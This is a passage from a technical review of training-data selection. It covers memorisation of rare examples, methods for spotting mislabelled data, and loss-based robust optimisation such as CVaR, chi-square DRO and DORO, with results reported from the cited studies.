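- Its label is ambiguous, which means that several answers are defensible and the dataset records only one. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, mention the question "What is on the shelf?" for a picture of a shelf with several objects on it.
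- Its input is corrupted and no longer shows what the label describes, like the images of random pixels that Hu and colleagues left under labels such as "frog".
- It is an outlier, an example whose input lies far from most of the data, whether or not its label is right. A single pencil drawing of a truck among thousands of photographs would be one.
- It is a rare valid example, with a correct label but of a kind that seldom occurs. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, give the case of a dog of an uncommon breed.

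These categories overlap because some describe the label, some the input and some how often similar examples occur. The drawing of the truck is an outlier and a rare valid example if its label is "truck", but an outlier with a wrong label if its label is "frog".

### Why one-off examples can be worth memorising

Large networks fit almost all of their training data, including the mistakes, and still predict well on new data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains this with an argument about rare examples:

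1. Each class is a mixture of many kinds. The class "bird" covers different species, seen from different angles and in different surroundings.
2. The frequencies of these kinds have a long tail. A few kinds are common, and a great many rare ones add up to a large share of the data.
3. A network predicts poorly on a kind until it has seen at least one example of it.
4. In a dataset of *n* examples, many kinds turn up exactly once. If such a kind makes up about 1/*n* of all data, learning its one example removes about 1/*n* of error. If the kind is far rarer than that, learning it gains almost nothing.
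5. A single sighting does not reveal how rare the kind is, so the best policy is to learn all the one-off examples, including the useless ones.

(In step 4, Feldman calls the useless examples "outliers", which is a narrower sense of the word than the one used here.)

Learning a one-off example generally means memorising it. Feldman measures memorisation as the probability that a network predicts the example's label when the example is in the training data, minus the same probability when it is not. A typical cat image scores near 0 because a network can learn to predict its label from the other cat images.

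The cost of not memorising depends on how common the one-off kinds really are. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind, the chance of seeing that kind exactly once in *n* draws is *n*α(1−α)^(*n*−1). Weighting each possible frequency by this chance gives the expected frequency of a kind that has turned up once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α(1−α)^(*n*−1)].

Feldman proved that every one-off example a learner gets wrong adds at least τ₁ to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner. For example, suppose there are *n* = 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds that follow Zipf's law, so the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17% of the examples are one-offs. Getting all of them wrong would add about 0.47 × 17%, or 8 percentage points, to the learner's error. A learner that ignores them but guesses among ten classes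 would get a tenth of them right, so it would add about 7 points to the 15% error that even the best learner makes.

Another of Feldman's distributions shows why step 5 holds. Half the data comes from kinds with a frequency of 1/*n* and half from kinds with a frequency of 1/*n*². In a sample of 100,000, about 18,000 one-offs would come from the more common kinds and nearly 50,000 from the rarer kinds, which will almost never appear again. Only 27% of the one-offs are therefore worth learning. A learner given the frequencies could ignore the rest with almost no loss of accuracy, but the sample doesn't contain that information.

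The argument depends on the shape of the tail. Feldman shows that if hardly any kinds have frequencies near 1/*n*, ignoring the kinds that appear only once adds almost no error, however many there are.

Feldman also considers wrong labels. If a mislabelled example is the only one of its kind, its label may still be the best available guess, in which case memorising it is the right policy, though the expected benefit shrinks as the label becomes less certain. If there are many other examples of the same kind, the right label can be learned from them, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

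### How much memorised images contribute

Feldman's model is abstract, and a later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), calls it unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets. To test the theory on real images, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. They then compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it.

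About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. The highly memorised images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, and the larger drop in accuracy means the useful ones outweighed the harmful ones.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs of a training image and a test image in which training on the first image raised the chance of correctly classifying the second by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended on only one training image. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 test images. Removing the training images in those CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 2% of the training set, reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy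 on the 888 test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop.

This is good evidence that single examples can matter. The size of the effect is partly an artefact, because the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or pictures from the same photo session, which are particularly common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs were weaker and mostly showed similar but separate scenes.

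In the same experiment, 18,099 CIFAR-100 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, but at most 1,015 of them noticeably helped the model classify a test image. Some of the others may help with kinds of picture that the 10,000 test images don't include. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of their features.

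### The cost of keeping or dropping them all

Suppose a pool of 100,000 examples contains 5,000 valid one-offs and 5,000 mislabeled examples, and these 10,000 have the highest losses. A rule based on loss can keep or drop them, but it can't tell the valid examples from the mislabeled ones.

If the tail resembles Feldman's Zipf example, each valid example that is the only one of its kind adds 0.47/100,000 to accuracy. Dropping all 5,000 then lowers accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points, assuming the network gets those kinds wrong without them.

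The harm from keeping a wrong label depends on how many predictions it affects. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, 5% random wrong labels would cause about 5 points of error. Neural networks can do better. In Hu and colleagues' runs with uniform sampling, 22.5% wrong labels raised the lowest error reached from 4.3% to 8.5%, or about 1 point when scaled down to 5% wrong labels. Pleiss and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 without early stopping. Its error was 25.0% with 20% wrong labels and 9.0% when trained on only the correctly labelled images, a difference of about 4 points when scaled the same way. Scaling in proportion is crude, but it gives a plausible range.

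| Policy | One-offs lost | Wrong labels kept | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 10,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 1 to 4 points |
| Drop all 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 2.4 points |
| Drop 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the one-offs | 500 | 500 | 0.3 to 0.6 points |

Which of the first two policies is better depends on how thoroughly the network memorises the wrong labels. Both are much worse than a filter that can tell the two kinds of example apart, even imperfectly.

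The table assumes that training otherwise uses the whole pool. A highest-loss rule with a 10% budget would instead train on exactly these 10,000 examples, so both categories would have an enrichment factor of 10 and half the labels in the update would be wrong.

### What a single loss value leaves out

The argument that loss alone can't separate a lone valid example from a wrong label has three premises:

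1. The loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the recorded label.
2. A lone valid example can get a low probability because no similar example supports its label. Suppose the only hairless dog in the data looks to the model like a cat, so that "cat" gets 0.9 and "dog" 0.02. With the correct label "dog", its loss is 3.9.
3. A wrong label can get the same low probability because many similar examples contradict it. An ordinary cat labelled "dog" may also get 0.9 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog", for a loss of 3.9.

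Any rule that uses only the loss therefore has to treat these two pictures alike. Scoring by entropy wouldn't help either, because the predicted probabilities are the same.

The first premise is true by definition. The other two are claims about what can happen, and they don't hold for every example. A network already trained on a large general photo collection may recognise the hairless dog straight away. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because loss can be useful evidence about a whole dataset without showing for certain what any particular example is. If most wrong labels in a dataset have losses near 6 and most valid one-offs have losses near 3, a cut-off at 4.5 separates most of them.

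*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, attributes a stronger claim to Feldman, that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare kinds are statistically indistinguishable at training time. This is convincing when the mislabelled example is the only one of its kind, but less so for the cat labelled "dog", because the data contains many other cats that contradict the label. A method that measures this contradiction could in principle find the mistake, and several methods try to do so by tracking each example through training.

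### Following an example through training

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted forgetting events, in which the network misclassifies an example that it classified correctly the last time it came up. On CIFAR-10, 31% of the training images were never forgotten in any of five runs. When the researchers changed 20% of the labels at random, the most forgotten images were wrongly labelled ones, and every wrongly labelled image was forgotten at least once.

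However, the number of forgetting events doesn't show why an example is forgotten. Adding heavy pixel noise to 20% of the images, without changing any labels, produced a similar pattern of forgetting. Often-forgotten examples can also be valuable. Toneva and colleagues removed blocks of 5,000 images and found that accuracy usually suffered more when the images in the block had more forgetting events. This trend reversed only at the extreme, which suggests that some of the most forgotten images were harmful. They describe separating harmful examples from very informative ones as an old, unsolved problem.

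*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) describes each training example with two numbers. Confidence is the average probability the model assigns to the example's label over all epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. Examples with low confidence and low variability are called "hard to learn", and those with high variability are called "ambiguous". These names describe the model's behavior, so an "ambiguous" example may have a clear label.

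The researchers flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a blank to fill from two options, to test whether wrong labels get low confidence scores. A simple classifier using only these scores separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly in a balanced test. But the researchers flipped only examples that were easy for the model, where a wrong label stands out most.

Natural mistakes were harder to identify. The same classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by how the two sentences relate. Two of the researchers relabelled samples by hand and judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples and 76% of the flagged SNLI examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, though the WinoGrande figure is based on at most 31 examples. Among unflagged examples, the shares were 13% for WinoGrande and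 4% for SNLI. The flag was therefore informative, but it did not distinguish mislabelled from ambiguous examples, and about a quarter to a third of the flagged examples were neither.

Deleting every example that is hard to learn would also remove useful data. Training on only the hardest-to-learn third of WinoGrande gave 77.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for the whole set. On test sentences from another source, training on the hardest third gave 87.2%, compared with 86.0% for the whole set. Some easy examples were still necessary. A model trained on only the 17% of examples with the highest variability performed no better than chance, and replacing a tenth of those with easy ones fixed this. Strict selection rules may therefore leave out examples that a network needs to start learning.

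Pleiss and colleagues' measure, the area under the margin, uses the network's logits, which are the raw scores it converts into probabilities. An example's margin is the logit of its recorded label minus the highest other logit, and the measure is the average margin over training. If a picture of a bird is labelled "dog", training on that picture raises its "dog" logit, but training on all the other birds raises its "bird" logit, so its margin is negative for most of training. If a picture of a dog is correctly labelled but hard to recognise, training on other dogs still raises its "dog" logit somewhat, so its margin tends to be smaller than a typical dog's but positive.

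Pleiss and colleagues set a cut-off for the average margin by moving some random examples into an invented extra class. The network can fit these only by memorising them, so their margins resemble those of mislabelled examples. The method flags any real example whose margin is below the 99th percentile of the invented class. A cut-off of zero would be unreliable, because up to 40% of the correctly labelled CIFAR-100 images had negative average margins when 40% of the labels were wrong. At high noise levels, at least 90% of the flagged examples were mislabelled, and the method found at least 90% of the mislabelled ones. It was least accurate at low noise on datasets with 100 or 200 classes.

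Deleting the flagged images worked well on average. With 20% noise on CIFAR-10, it reduced the error from 25.0% to 9.8%, close to the 9.0% from training on only the correctly labelled images. On the original CIFAR-100, deleting 13% of the data lowered the error by 1.2 points. These averages don't show what happened to rare kinds of image. A valid example with no similar examples can also be fitted only by memorisation, so its margin probably falls in the same range as the invented class's, and the filter would delete it.

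Maini and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training in two stages. They split the data in half, trained a network on one half until its predictions matched every label, and then continued training on the other half only. An example's second-split forgetting time is the epoch of the second stage after which the network's prediction never matches the example's label again. If the first half contains a cat labeled "dog", the network soon stops predicting "dog" for it, because the second half contains many ordinary cats labeled "cat". If the second half contains nothing like a particular rare example, training on it doesn't change the prediction for that example in a consistent direction, and the network forgets the example only slowly.

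The proof is for a simplified linear model in which the different kinds of examples share no features. Even there the difference is temporary, because after enough training the network forgets the rare examples too. The method is also sensitive to the learning rate of the second stage. The network may forget nothing if the rate is very low, and everything if it is very high.

Maini and colleagues compared several signals on data with 10% wrong labels. The table gives the chance that a signal ranks a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. Guessing would score 0.5.

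| Signal | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forgetting events | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Epoch after which the network always gets the example right | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Share of epochs in which the network gets it right | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Average probability of the label | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting ranks combined | 0.958 | 0.926 |

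In their own results, second-split forgetting time did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than the average probability, which is essentially the confidence score from *Dataset Cartography*, and worse on CIFAR-100 than the share of correct epochs. This contradicts their claim that it outperforms the alternatives on every dataset. The combination was best on both. Forgetting events scored badly, probably because the network learns many wrong labels so late that it has little time to forget them.

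Forgetting time is much less useful for finding rare examples. Maini and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 in which each class contained five subgroups of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. An image's learning time was strongly related to the size of its subgroup, but its forgetting time was not. When a network learns an image late, forgetting it quickly afterwards suggests a wrong label, and forgetting it slowly suggests a rare example.

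That interpretation can still be wrong when a rare example resembles another class. In a network trained to tell horses from aeroplanes, the images forgotten earliest included horses against blue skies and planes against green backgrounds. Their labels were correct, but the network had associated blue with planes and green with horses, so ordinary pictures in the second half contradicted them. The hairless dog that looks like a cat would probably have the same problem. Following an example through training can separate wrong labels from rare examples that resemble nothing else, but it can't reliably separate them from rare examples that resemble another class.

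More recent selectors for language models compare gradients instead of recording a history of predictions, but have a similar weakness. LOOM, for example, gave low weights to some correct, well-formed examples because they conflicted with the rest of their batch.

### Questions that a model cannot learn

Low confidence throughout training can also mean that the task is beyond the model. Karamcheti and colleagues found this in active learning, where a program chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. They tested eight selection methods with five models on four datasets of questions about pictures. Some methods picked examples the model was uncertain about, and others picked examples unlike those already picked. None consistently beat random selection, and some did worse.

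Label noise can't explain this, because the methods choose examples before their labels are known. To find the cause, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the data and computed each example's confidence and variability as in *Dataset Cartography*. In VQA-2, a standard set of more than 400,000 questions, 25–30% of the examples had low confidence and low variability, meaning the model never learned them. The selection methods picked many of these examples early and moved to easier questions only when few of them were left.

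*Dataset Cartography* associates this region with labelling errors, but these datasets contained too few errors to account for it. Karamcheti and colleagues inspected 100 hard examples from VQA-2 and 100 from GQA, another of the datasets, and all of them fell into recognisable groups. The VQA-2 questions required reading text in the picture or knowing facts that the picture didn't show. The GQA questions had several possible answers or required several steps of reasoning.

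The researchers call these groups collective outliers, meaning examples that resemble one another but differ as a group from the rest of the data. They make up a quarter of the dataset, so they aren't rare, and many have correct labels. Whether they can be learned depends on the model. A model that can read text would learn to answer "What is the first word on the black car?", but more updates won't help a model that can't.

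When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly collective outliers, active learning needed a half to a third as many examples as random selection to reach the same accuracy. Removing 25% or 10% helped less. This supports their explanation, but removing outliers this way isn't a practical remedy for active learning, because they had to train on the whole labelled pool to decide what to remove.

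The study tested selection by uncertainty and diversity, not by loss. But a question that a model never learns to answer keeps a high loss, so selecting the examples with the highest loss would probably favour it too. Such a question might stay near the top of the ranking for the whole training run, unlike a wrong label that a large network eventually memorises.

### Keeping only the small losses

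Some methods for noisy data use the opposite rule and train only on examples with low losses. A trimmed loss leaves out a fixed share of the highest losses and averages the rest. *Co-teaching* (2018) trains two networks at once. Each selects low-loss examples for the other, so neither trains only on its own selections.

This works well against random label noise. In Pleiss and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, Co-teaching had an error of 11.2% with 20% noise and 13.5% with 40% noise, compared with 25.0% and 43.3% for ordinary training and 9.0% and 9.7% for training on only the correctly labelled images. Co-teaching failed at 80% noise, where its error was 80.7%.

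For a lone valid example, such as a hairless dog, trimming has the same effect as deletion, and the effect can sustain itself. A rule that selects the highest-loss examples trains on the dog until its loss falls. Trimming selects the lowest-loss examples, so it skips the dog, and the dog's loss stays high enough that it is skipped again. The dog enters training only if the network learns enough from other examples to recognise it. Trimming works because the same mechanism keeps out wrong labels.

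The share of examples trimmed also matters. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the rule drops 10% of the examples, at least half of the dropped examples have correct labels. These have the highest losses of all the correctly labelled examples, so rare kinds are probably over-represented among them.

Experiments on removing data suggest that this filtering does harm, though they didn't test Co-teaching itself. Maini and colleagues found that removing the images a network learned last hurt accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 more than removing random ones. Removing the images that the network forgot soonest in the second stage did less damage than random removal, and it improved accuracy when the data contained label noise. Feldman and Zhang conclude from their removal experiments that any technique that limits memorisation will hurt underrepresented groups disproportionately. Average accuracy can easily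 hide this. If a group makes up 2% of the test data and the filter lowers its accuracy from 70% to 40%, the average falls by only 0.6 points, and the filter may gain more than that by removing wrong labels.

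## Whether training on the highest losses protects groups without group labels

If discarding the examples with the highest losses tends to hurt rare groups, training on them might help, and part of the argument for this has been proved mathematically. Suppose a network has to recognise blond hair in photographs and does badly on blond men because it has seen few of them. Their photographs then have high losses, so a rule that selects high-loss examples will favour them even if nobody has recorded which photographs show men.

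### A bound that covers every large group

The conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure widely used in finance, is the mean loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. If three of ten examples have losses of 5, 3 and 1 and the other seven each have a loss of 0.1, the average loss is 0.97, but the CVaR at α = 0.2 is 4, the mean of the two highest losses.

If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, its average loss cannot exceed the CVaR:

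1. Take the group's own worst examples until they amount to a fraction α of the whole dataset. The group is large enough for this.
2. Their mean loss is at least the group's average, because step 1 left out only the group's lowest losses.
3. No set of that size can have a higher mean loss than the worst fraction α of the whole dataset, and that mean is the CVaR.

The proof uses no information about the group except its size, so it covers all sufficiently large groups at once, including those nobody has thought of.

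The bound is weaker for a group whose share of the data, *p*, is smaller than α. Its total loss is still no more than the total over the worst fraction α, so its average loss is at most α/*p* times the CVaR. For a group with 1% of the data and α = 10%, the bound is ten times the CVaR.

The bound also only limits how high a group's loss can be, so it can fall while the group's loss rises. Suppose that, among 100 examples, ten members of a group each have a loss of 1, ten other examples each have a loss of 5, and the rest have losses near zero. At α = 10%, the CVaR is 5. If training lowers the ten other losses to 2 but raises the group's losses to 2, the CVaR falls to 2. The bound is most informative when losses differ much more between groups than within them.

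Minimising CVaR is one form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the highest average loss that reweighting the data can produce while staying within a set distance of the original data. For CVaR, this limit means that no example can have more than 1/α times its usual weight. The average loss is highest when the fraction α of examples with the highest losses get this maximum weight and the rest get none. Selecting the highest losses with a budget of α gives examples these same weights, and 1/α is also the highest enrichment factor possible at that budget.

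Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, instead measured the distance by the average squared change in the weights (the chi-square divergence). Their method weights each example by how far its loss exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, a loss of 6 counts five times as much as a loss of 2. They proved that allowing a distance of (1/α − 1)² bounds the loss of every group that makes up at least α of the data. For α = 10%, that distance is 81, but a distance of 1/α − 1, or 9, is enough to shift all the weight onto a group of that size. Their choice is therefore more cautious than the bound requires, and it gives very high losses more influence because a larger distance allows more extreme weights.

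### From the whole dataset to a batch

The gradient of the CVaR is the average gradient of the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. A small change in the parameters may move examples in or out of that fraction, but this doesn't affect the gradient because the examples that swap places have equal losses. With a budget of α, the highest-loss rule computes the same average within each batch, so it approximately follows the gradient of the CVaR.

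Small batches make the approximation worse. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the data and has a loss of 5 on each example, all other losses are zero, and α is 1%. The CVaR is 5. A batch of 100 keeps one example, but 37% of such batches contain no examples from the group, so the average loss of the kept examples is about 3.2. A batch of 1,000 keeps ten, and the average is about 4.4. When a batch has too few of the worst examples, it also keeps some with lower losses. Batches with too many can't offset this, because the number of kept examples is fixed. Batches therefore underestimate the CVaR on average, and the worst examples get less weight than they would in theory.

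Kawaguchi and Lu's formula describes the same effect exactly. In their objective, an example's weight falls gradually with its rank, while in the CVaR it drops to zero at α. The gradual fall becomes steeper as the batch grows.

### When a badly served group leaves

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to protect unlabelled groups because ordinary training can make a small disparity grow. Their example is a speech recogniser that makes more errors on minority accents. Some speakers with those accents stop using it, so the next version trains on less of their speech and makes even more errors on it.

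In their model, a group's expected number of users in the next round is the current number times the fraction who stay, plus new arrivals. For one simulation, they set the fraction who leave equal to the error rate and gave each of two groups 1,000 arrivals per round. At a constant error rate, a group's size settles at 1,000 divided by that rate, which is 100,000 users at 1% error and 2,000 at 50% error. A group with 50% error would therefore be only 2% of the total if the other had 1% error. The simulation started with equal groups and similarly high accuracy on both. Random fluctuations then made one group slightly smaller, and ordinary training favoured the larger one. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data came from the smaller group.

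In another of their examples, the model has only one parameter. Half the users want the number −1 and half want 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the number they want and the model's answer. The answer 0 treats both groups equally and minimises the average loss. But if the fraction of users who stay falls exponentially as their loss rises, any small imbalance grows until the answer suits only one group.

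In the theory of Hashimoto and colleagues, chi-square DRO keeps any group's share of users from collapsing by bounding every group's loss in each round, provided the developer knows a lower limit on the smallest group's share. In a text autocomplete task with crowd workers, it also raised minority users' satisfaction. These results support giving more weight to high losses when those losses come from users the model serves badly. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether that holds in data with many errors.

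### Training twice and balancing groups

*Just Train Twice* (2021) uses errors to find neglected groups, but only once instead of at every step. It trains an ordinary model for a few epochs and collects the training examples that model gets wrong. A second model then trains on all the data, with those examples repeated, for instance, 20 times. The first run is short because an undertrained model probably relies on shortcuts that work for most examples, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them. Its errors should therefore include many of the examples where those shortcuts fail.

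Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this method with simpler ones on four datasets:

- CelebA has photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair.
- Waterbirds has land and water birds pasted onto different backgrounds.
- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide how they relate.
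- CivilComments has online comments, and the task is to recognise toxic ones.

A group is a combination of a class and another attribute, such as blond men. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Every method used group labels in the validation data to choose its settings and stopping point, except in the last column, where each used average accuracy instead.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average without group labels in validation |
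|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Classes sampled equally | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Groups sampled equally | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Groups cut to equal size | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

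In these runs, Just Train Twice clearly beat uniform sampling only on CivilComments, by 6.5 points. On CelebA it was 4 points worse, though its results there varied a lot between runs. Sampling classes equally, which also needs no group labels in training, did better on average.

When group labels are available, simple balancing is hard to outperform. Group DRO, which trains for the labelled group with the highest loss, was clearly the best method only on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, where the smallest group has 56 images, the best result came from cutting every group to that size. This left 224 of 4,795 images for training, though the model had already learned general visual features from ImageNet.

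The results in the last column are a bigger problem for methods that claim to work without group labels. *Just Train Twice* assumes that group labels may be available for a small validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, its result fell by almost 20 points, to below that of uniform sampling. Labelling a small validation set is much cheaper than labelling all the training data, but someone must still decide in advance which groups matter.

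### Discarding the very highest losses

Training on the highest losses also gives more weight to bad data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed this in *DORO* using COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. On the 5,049 training examples, both CVaR and chi-square DRO did worse than ordinary training, and their test accuracy fluctuated sharply between epochs. The researchers then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, both DRO methods became stable and outperformed ordinary training. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training did slightly worse, while the DRO methods did much worse and became unstable again.

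The researchers call the removed examples outliers, a word they also use for wrong labels, but nobody checked what these examples were. A model trained the ordinary way predicts only 69% of COMPAS test cases correctly, so many of the 1,000 may have been people whose behaviour the recorded information couldn't predict. The flipped labels are better evidence, because the researchers knew those were wrong.

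Their remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), trims each batch before applying DRO. The CVaR version works as follows:

1. Sort the batch by loss.
2. Discard the fraction ε with the highest losses.
3. Train on the worst fraction α of the remaining examples.

They tested it on COMPAS with four overlapping groups, and on CelebA and CivilComments with 16 groups each. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

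| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.3 / 68.8 | 95.0 / 53.9 | 92.0 / 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 / 68.2 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 89.1 / 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 / 69.1 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 90.5 / 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.9 / 67.3 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 90.1 / 65.6 |
| Chi-square with DORO | 69.6 / 69.2 | 82.2 / 68.3 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

The CelebA results are the best evidence that high-loss training can help a neglected group. Plain CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points, and trimming with DORO added almost 6 more while recovering most of the average accuracy that CVaR had lost. Trimming also reduced the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs from 11.5 points to 4.0, compared with 0.7 for ordinary training. On COMPAS the gains over ordinary training were below half a point, and on CivilComments the margins of error overlap.

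The bound on group losses probably doesn't explain the gain on CelebA. The smallest group there, blond men, has 1,387 of 162,770 images, or 0.85%. The best α was 0.1 for plain CVaR and 0.2 with DORO. At α = 0.2, the bound for this group is more than 20 times the CVaR. Zhai and colleagues found that values of α near the true group size worked less well.

The results are also sensitive to ε, the fraction of each batch that DORO discards. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was highest at ε = 0.005 and fell at larger values. The DORO paper suggests that about 0.5% of the dataset may be noise. However, a batch of 400 images contains 3.4 blond men on average, and DORO discards two images from it at ε = 0.005 and four at ε = 0.01. The fall in accuracy might therefore also come from discarding members of a small group.

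These accuracies again depended on group labels in validation. When Zhai and colleagues chose the CelebA model by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.2% to 45.4% for CVaR with DORO and from 53.9% to 45.8% for ordinary training. For chi-square DRO, it fell to 20.7%. Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR didn't help either, because a lower CVaR doesn't always mean a lower loss for the worst group. Without group labels, ordinary training did slightly better under every selection rule they tried.

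### Twenty group members and thirty outliers

Whether trimming helps depends on how rare-group examples and harmful outliers rank by loss. Suppose 1,000 candidates include 20 members of a rare group and 30 harmful outliers, and all 50 have higher losses than the other 950. A plain rule trains on the 20 examples with the highest losses. A trimming rule discards the top 30 and trains on the next 20. The table shows which examples each rule selects.

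| Order of the losses | Plain rule | Trimming rule |
|---|---|---|
| All outliers above the group | 20 outliers | 20 group members |
| Outliers and group randomly interleaved | 12 outliers, 8 group members on average | 12 outliers, 8 group members on average |
| Group above all outliers | 20 group members | 20 outliers |

When the outliers all have the highest losses, trimming raises the group's enrichment factor from 0 under the plain rule to 50, the highest possible. The bound on the group's loss also holds under the plain rule, but the network can lower the CVaR by memorising outliers without learning anything about the group.

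When the losses are interleaved, trimming discards 12 of the 20 group members on average. The rule then selects the same mixture as the plain rule, so trimming doesn't help, and the group members it discards are those on which the model does worst. Some interleaving is likely in practice, since a rare valid example and a wrong label can have the same loss.

Even when the outliers all have the highest losses, the rule needs a good estimate of how many there are. If it discards only 15 examples, it selects 15 outliers and 5 group members. If it discards 50, using an ε of 5% instead of the true 3%, it removes the entire group it is supposed to protect. Zhai and colleagues' theory allows this larger ε, because it requires only that ε be no smaller than the true share of outliers.

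They also proved that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. Suppose there are only two possible models. Model A has a loss of 5 on a particular 2% of the data and zero on the rest, while model B has a loss of 0.5 on everything. At α = 10%, if the 2% are genuine, A has a CVaR of 5 × 0.02/0.1 = 1 and B has 0.5, so B is better. If they are outliers, A has a CVaR of zero on the clean data and B still has 0.5, so A is better. The training data is identical in both cases, so any method that uses only this data risks choosing the model whose CVaR is 0.5 higher. Group labels or a few trusted examples could show whether the 2% are genuine.

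### What the guarantees cover

Zhai and colleagues proved that every group with a share of at least α has an average loss no higher than the larger of two numbers. One is three times the trimmed CVaR, and the other is

(3σ/α) · √(ε/(1−ε)),

where σ is an upper limit on the root mean square of the losses on clean data.

This guarantee is weak for small groups. Even without it, a group with a share of α cannot have an average loss above σ/√α, because its squared losses alone would push the root mean square above σ. The formula lowers this limit only if α exceeds 9ε/(1−ε), or roughly nine times the share of discarded examples. At the best ε on CelebA, this excludes every group below about 4.5% of the data, including blond men. With the 1,000 candidates, the group would need to be at least 14 times as large.

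Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that DORO's theorems describe the model that minimises the trimmed objective, but nobody has proved that the batch algorithm finds this model or comes close to it. They also object that the theorems rest on assumptions about the losses, whereas assumptions in robust statistics are usually about the data.

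In their counterexample, the task is to estimate the centre of a cloud of points, with squared distance as the loss. They set α to 1, which leaves only the trimming step. Suppose the clean points have 100 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, so nearly all lie about 10 units from the true centre, in every direction. Outliers make up 10% of the data and all lie at one spot, also 10 units from the true centre. The average of all the data is 1 unit from the true centre, towards the outliers. From that average, the squared distance is 81 to each outlier and about 101 to a typical clean point, so discarding the highest 10% of losses removes only clean points. The outliers' share rises to 11%, and the next estimate is slightly further from the true centre.

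Trimming fails here because the outliers have already influenced the model that computes the losses. It could fail in a similar way in a neural network that has begun to memorise wrong labels, although Li and colleagues didn't test one.

Their own method uses techniques from robust statistics, rather than trimming by loss, to estimate the averages that training needs, even if an adversary has replaced a fraction ε of the data. They prove that its error is at most proportional to √ε and that the algorithm runs efficiently, but only for models such as linear and logistic regression. The method also protects against a different kind of change from the one CVaR covers: the inputs shift by a small distance. For the losses they study, this protection amounts to adding a penalty on large parameters. They chose this kind of change partly because CVaR and similar measures are very sensitive to outliers.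 Their result therefore doesn't extend the CVaR bound for unlabelled groups to contaminated data.

### When the network fits everything

A further objection applies even to perfectly clean data. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of class weights faded over long training, and Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, gives a proof for a broad class of reweighting methods. The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples:

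1. Each update changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs.
2. However the weights vary, the total change is therefore also a weighted sum of those inputs.
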